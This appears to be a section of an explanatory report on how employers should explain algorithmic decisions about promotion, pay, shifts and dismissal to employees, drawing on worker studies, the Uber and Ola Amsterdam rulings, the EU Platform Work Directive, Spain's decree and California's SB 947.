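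An applicant gets one result, whereas an employee may get a new schedule every week and a new bonus every month, so one error in the data can cost the employee money repeatedly. Employees also have a manager, who may know things that are missing from the software's data, and perhaps a union or a works council (a body of elected employee representatives). A mistake also usually harms employees more, because a dismissed employee loses an income they were living on, while a rejected applicant is no worse off than before.

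### Promotion

Employees need to know the criteria for promotion before the employer starts collecting the data, because nobody can redo a year's work.

Suppose the technician applies for a senior post and learns that they averaged 5 visits a day while their colleagues averaged 6. Both figures are correct, but the technician had a rural route and drove for two and a half hours of an eight-hour day, while the colleagues drove for one. Excluding driving, the technician averaged 66 minutes per visit (330 ÷ 5) and the colleagues 70 (420 ÷ 6), so the technician was slightly faster. A useful explanation gives the figures, the period they cover and any differences in the work that affect the comparison. Colorado's sample promotion notice names only performance scores and a technical test, so it would not show the difference in driving time.

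Employees should also be told what the manager did with the software's rating. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* reports that managers who are free to ignore an algorithmic rating tend to use it when they like the result. Many want to avoid justifying a low rating to an unhappy employee. Two technicians with the same software rating could therefore get different final ratings, and each needs to see the software's rating, the final rating and the reason for any difference between them.

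Describing the successful candidate is harder here than in hiring, because the technician probably knows who got the post. The employer can say which criteria decided the outcome without disclosing the colleague's figures.

### Shifts and pay

Employers would do better to publish the rules once, itemise each payment and let employees look up individual decisions. Sending a separate letter about every shift and visit would give employees too many messages.

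Suppose the employer pays a monthly bonus of £150 to technicians whose customer ratings average at least 4.9 out of 5. In March our technician receives nineteen fives and a one, which average 4.8. "Your rating was below target" is true but of little use. If the employer shows the target, the average and which visit was rated one, the technician can reply that the scheduling software had sent them two hours late.

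The employer should announce changes to the rules before they take effect. If the target had been 4.8 in February, the technician would have lost £150 in March for work that would have earned the bonus a month earlier.

When software assigns shifts, employees need to know which facts it uses, such as skills, availability and past refusals. If turning down a Sunday shift in May reduces a technician's chance of overtime in June, the technician should know that before turning it down.

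### Discipline and dismissal

People already employed should get the explanation before the decision takes effect, while they can still change it. The explanation should give details they can respond to, such as "From 10:10 to 10:50 on 3 March, your van was parked at an address with no scheduled visit," rather than "We detected irregular activity." A technician given the time and place can explain that they were waiting at a supplier for a part.

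Employers have a reasonable argument for keeping some details of fraud detection secret, since an employee who knows that the software flags stops of 30 minutes can leave after 29. But the employer can withhold that threshold and still show the technician the record of the 40 minutes. If it then dismisses the technician, it should name the person who decided, say what evidence that person examined and how they dealt with the technician's reply, and explain how to appeal.

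### What employees ask for

Hyanghee Park of Seoul National University and three colleagues interviewed 21 workers for a 2021 study on why employees resist algorithmic evaluation. They identified six burdens, which they called emotional, mental, bias, manipulation, privacy and social. The workers wanted to know how the system worked and why it gave a particular result, and they wanted people and AI to evaluate them together.

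Employers might not agree to any of this, so the researchers next included them in the discussion. *Designing Fair AI in Human Resource Management* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) describes workshops with 24 employees, 6 employers, 11 HR managers and 9 AI or business experts. Participants first designed an AI evaluation system that suited their own group. They then debated each other's ideas, which a moderator relayed between sessions, and looked for compromises.

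Employees asked which facts the system uses, what logic it follows, what part AI plays in the evaluation and who can change the final decision. Most also wanted detailed reasons for their own results. One HR manager said staff used to accept a grade from A to D with brief feedback, but now want to know how the company arrived at the grade.

HR managers and employers raised several objections. One manager predicted that if staff knew the company was checking emails, they would write one every five minutes. Others feared complaints, a loss of authority, and rivals using leaked evaluations to poach their best people. Some employees also worried that people would game the measures, and one pointed out that counting reports would encourage people to produce several poor ones. Several experts, and two employers who sell AI products, replied that a measure people can game is badly designed. This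 reply is more convincing for employees than for applicants, because an employer wants its staff to work towards the target. If the technician's employer counts only visits, it should expect hurried repairs whether or not it publishes the rule.

An expert also warned that the reasons for a prediction may be poor advice. Countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel Prizes, but eating chocolate does not produce laureates. If software predicts better evaluations for employees who answer email at night, the employer can truthfully tell someone that their email habits affected their rating, but it has no grounds for telling them to work at night.

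Detailed reasons can also hurt people. An HR manager said her company normally gives only a rough summary, but shows almost everything, including comments from colleagues, to the few who insist. None of them had complained again, and she concluded that the facts had hurt them. But they may equally have been satisfied, or have decided that complaining was pointless.

The groups came closest to agreeing on partial disclosure, with a clear account of the process and an outside audit of the algorithm. Employees accepted the audit only if someone explained the results to them. The workshops are a good source of arguments, but they don't reliably show how common each view is, because the researchers recruited through social media and personal contacts, and most participants had never worked under such a system.

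Other research suggests that a list of factors will not address every concern. LaViers (2021) cites earlier work in which employees worried that AI would judge their performance without its context, as with the rural route. CUHK Business School's *Would you trust AI to decide your pay rise?* warns that employees may find algorithmic personnel decisions colder and less human. A manager can help with both concerns by going through the figures with the technician, provided the manager understands the figures and can correct them.

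### The Uber and Ola rulings

The best-known court cases on explaining decisions to workers come from ride-hailing apps. Several drivers in the UK and one in Portugal sued Uber and Ola, with support from the App Drivers & Couriers Union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. They sued in Amsterdam because both companies controlled their drivers' data from the Netherlands. The drivers relied on the GDPR's right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three rulings on 4 April 2023.

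| Case | What the drivers wanted to know | The company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Uber: everyday work | How software matched drivers with passengers and set fares, and how Uber calculated average ratings | It had supplied a general description of the data |
| Uber: deactivations | What lay behind the fraud accusations that cost drivers their accounts | Staff had investigated every case |
| Ola | How it produced fraud scores and "earning profiles" and allocated rides | It had supplied some files and documents |

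The deactivation case depended on what Uber's staff had done. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków investigated manually whenever software flagged possible fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown that these investigations were much more than symbolic. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and the court had no example of the team talking to a driver before deciding whether to make a block permanent. In 2021, however, the lower court did not accept that the suspensions had taken place without human input, as VICE's *Landmark ruling forces Uber to share data with drivers in the Netherlands* reported.

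The appeal court ordered Uber to give the deactivated drivers the personal data behind the decisions, so that they could check whether the data were accurate and lawfully used. WageIndicator reports that, in the case about everyday work, Uber had one month to comply or face a penalty.

*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch legal commentary, reports that the companies had to disclose the factors in a decision and their respective weights "at an aggregated level", in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. The court granted most of the requests but refused one driver's. It also rejected the companies' trade-secret defence, because they could protect their secrets by withholding only some of the information. The EU's highest court later took a similar approach to credit scores.

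However, the court limited this right to decisions made solely by automated means. Metikoš criticises the court's reading of the text and prefers that of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 ordered an explanation of a partly automated decision. The court's limit affects ordinary employees more than drivers, because most employees have a manager who takes at least some part in decisions.

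In October 2023 a Dutch court found that Uber had still not given two deactivated drivers the explanations the appeal court had ordered. The penalty was €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). At that rate, Uber had been in breach for 146 days.

In a separate case in August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber a far larger sum, €824,990,000, after complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports the authority's findings that software had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough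 about these decisions. Uber has appealed. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands Data Protection Authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations* quotes Uber's reply that suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation.

### New duties to workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, closes much of the gap that the Amsterdam court left, but only for people who work through apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, which a driver will normally have to rely on against a company. The directive gives people a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, so a company can no longer avoid the duty by showing that a person took part. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give written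 reasons for such a decision, or for refusing payment, by the day it takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

These rights also cover self-employed people. This matters for drivers because in January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all Uber drivers as employees (Eurofound, *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers*, 2026).

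Spain has gone further for ordinary employees. Its Royal Decree 723/2026 took effect on 5 October 2026 and generally applies to jobs that last more than four weeks. According to *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026), employers must tell each worker in writing about any automated decision system. If the system is used in decisions on matters such as hours, tasks, pay, promotion or dismissal, they must also explain its guidelines, criteria and operating rules. New staff must receive this information before they start. Existing staff can ask for it, and the employer then has 30 working days to answer. It can't simply refer them to a law or a collective agreement.

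This explanation is procedural. A Spanish technician could learn that the bonus depends on an average rating of 4.9, but the decree does not appear to entitle them to learn which visit lowered their own average. They would have to use their GDPR right to a copy of their data to find that out.

California's SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027. Among other things, it bars employers from using automated systems to break employment law, to infer an employee's protected status, or to predict and punish workers' use of their legal rights. Its rules on human review and explanation cover only discipline and dismissal. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If an employer relies on one primarily, a person must corroborate the result, and the employee must receive a separate written notice. The technician's notice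 could read:

> We relied primarily on an automated system when we decided to dismiss you. A person reviewed the decision and corroborated the system's output. You have a right to a description of your data that the system used. You can contact Ana Ruiz to request it or to get more information. The law forbids us to retaliate against you for using your rights.

That would comply, although it gives no reason for the dismissal. If the technician asks, the employer must provide a "meaningful, objective description" of the data, which might reveal that the system used the van's location on 3 March. An earlier version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would have given workers a copy of the last 12 months of their data, which would have been much better for finding errors. Earlier versions also covered account deactivation and referred to "workers". The final law refers to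 "employees", so it probably excludes self-employed drivers.

The corroboration requirement also has a weakness, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the system's output. A reviewer could check the location record, confirm that the van stopped for 40 minutes, and never ask why. But an employer cannot easily escape the law by claiming that the manager made the decision. Once a case establishes that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation.

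In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive quotes his complaint that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools. This is a fair objection to sending notices about every scheduling program, but it hardly justifies leaving the reasons out of a dismissal notice.

### Notices about AI and layoffs

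New York, Connecticut and, from July 2027, California require employers to disclose whether AI contributed to mass layoffs, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). These laws concern AI that replaces workers, whether or not software chose whom to dismiss. If the technician's employer cuts ten of 40 jobs because a chatbot now solves simple faults by phone, the notice would give the reason for the cuts but not the reason the technician was among the ten.

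The notices may not even show how often AI causes layoffs. In the year after New York added its question, no employer there cited AI. Nationally, employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in 2026 through the end of November, according to a firm that tracks such cuts. The figures cover different places and kinds of announcement, but the contrast suggests that employers do not reliably give candid answers on a form.

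### Telling each employee or telling the union

Accurate individual explanations can hide a pattern among employees, as they can among applicants. Suppose 17 of the 40 technicians lose their March bonus, and each receives an accurate statement about a bad rating. Their union compares the statements and finds that 12 of the 15 technicians on rural routes lost the bonus, but only 5 of the 25 in the city did. The union can then ask whether the scheduling software allows too little driving time.

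Uber drivers have built such a comparison from individual requests for data. In 2021 the lower court in Amsterdam rejected the argument that they were abusing their rights by acting together, and accepted that unions could pool the results, according to TaxiPoint's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*. A foundation, Stichting WIE International, has since used data obtained this way for a class action over automated pay and ride allocation. Its summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, cites a preliminary estimate that 48% of drivers in the Dutch data ended up earning less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the UK data the share was 66.7%. The foundation commissioned these estimates for its own case, and the court has yet to test them. No driver could have produced such figures alone, because a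 fall in one person's pay might come from fewer passengers or different hours.

Collecting data one request at a time is slow, and the law can require employers to inform workers' representatives directly. Since 2021, Spanish works councils have had a right to learn the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions or jobs. The Platform Work Directive entitles workers' representatives to detailed information about automated systems and individual workers to a concise version. Representatives can also bring in an expert, whom platforms with more than 250 workers in a country generally have to pay for. Giving technical detail to representatives works better than sending it to every employee, and representatives can object to a rule before it costs anyone money.

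Relying on representatives also has limits. Many workplaces have no union or works council, and a union may defend a rule that suits most of its members at the expense of a few. Under SB 947, a collective agreement can waive the law if it does so clearly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management, so the technician's rights could depend on how well the union bargains. Representatives should usually receive group figures rather than individual ratings, because even without names it is easy to work out whose ratings are whose in a team of 40. They also need the technician's help to correct a record about a single morning, because the technician knows why the van stood still for 40 minutes.
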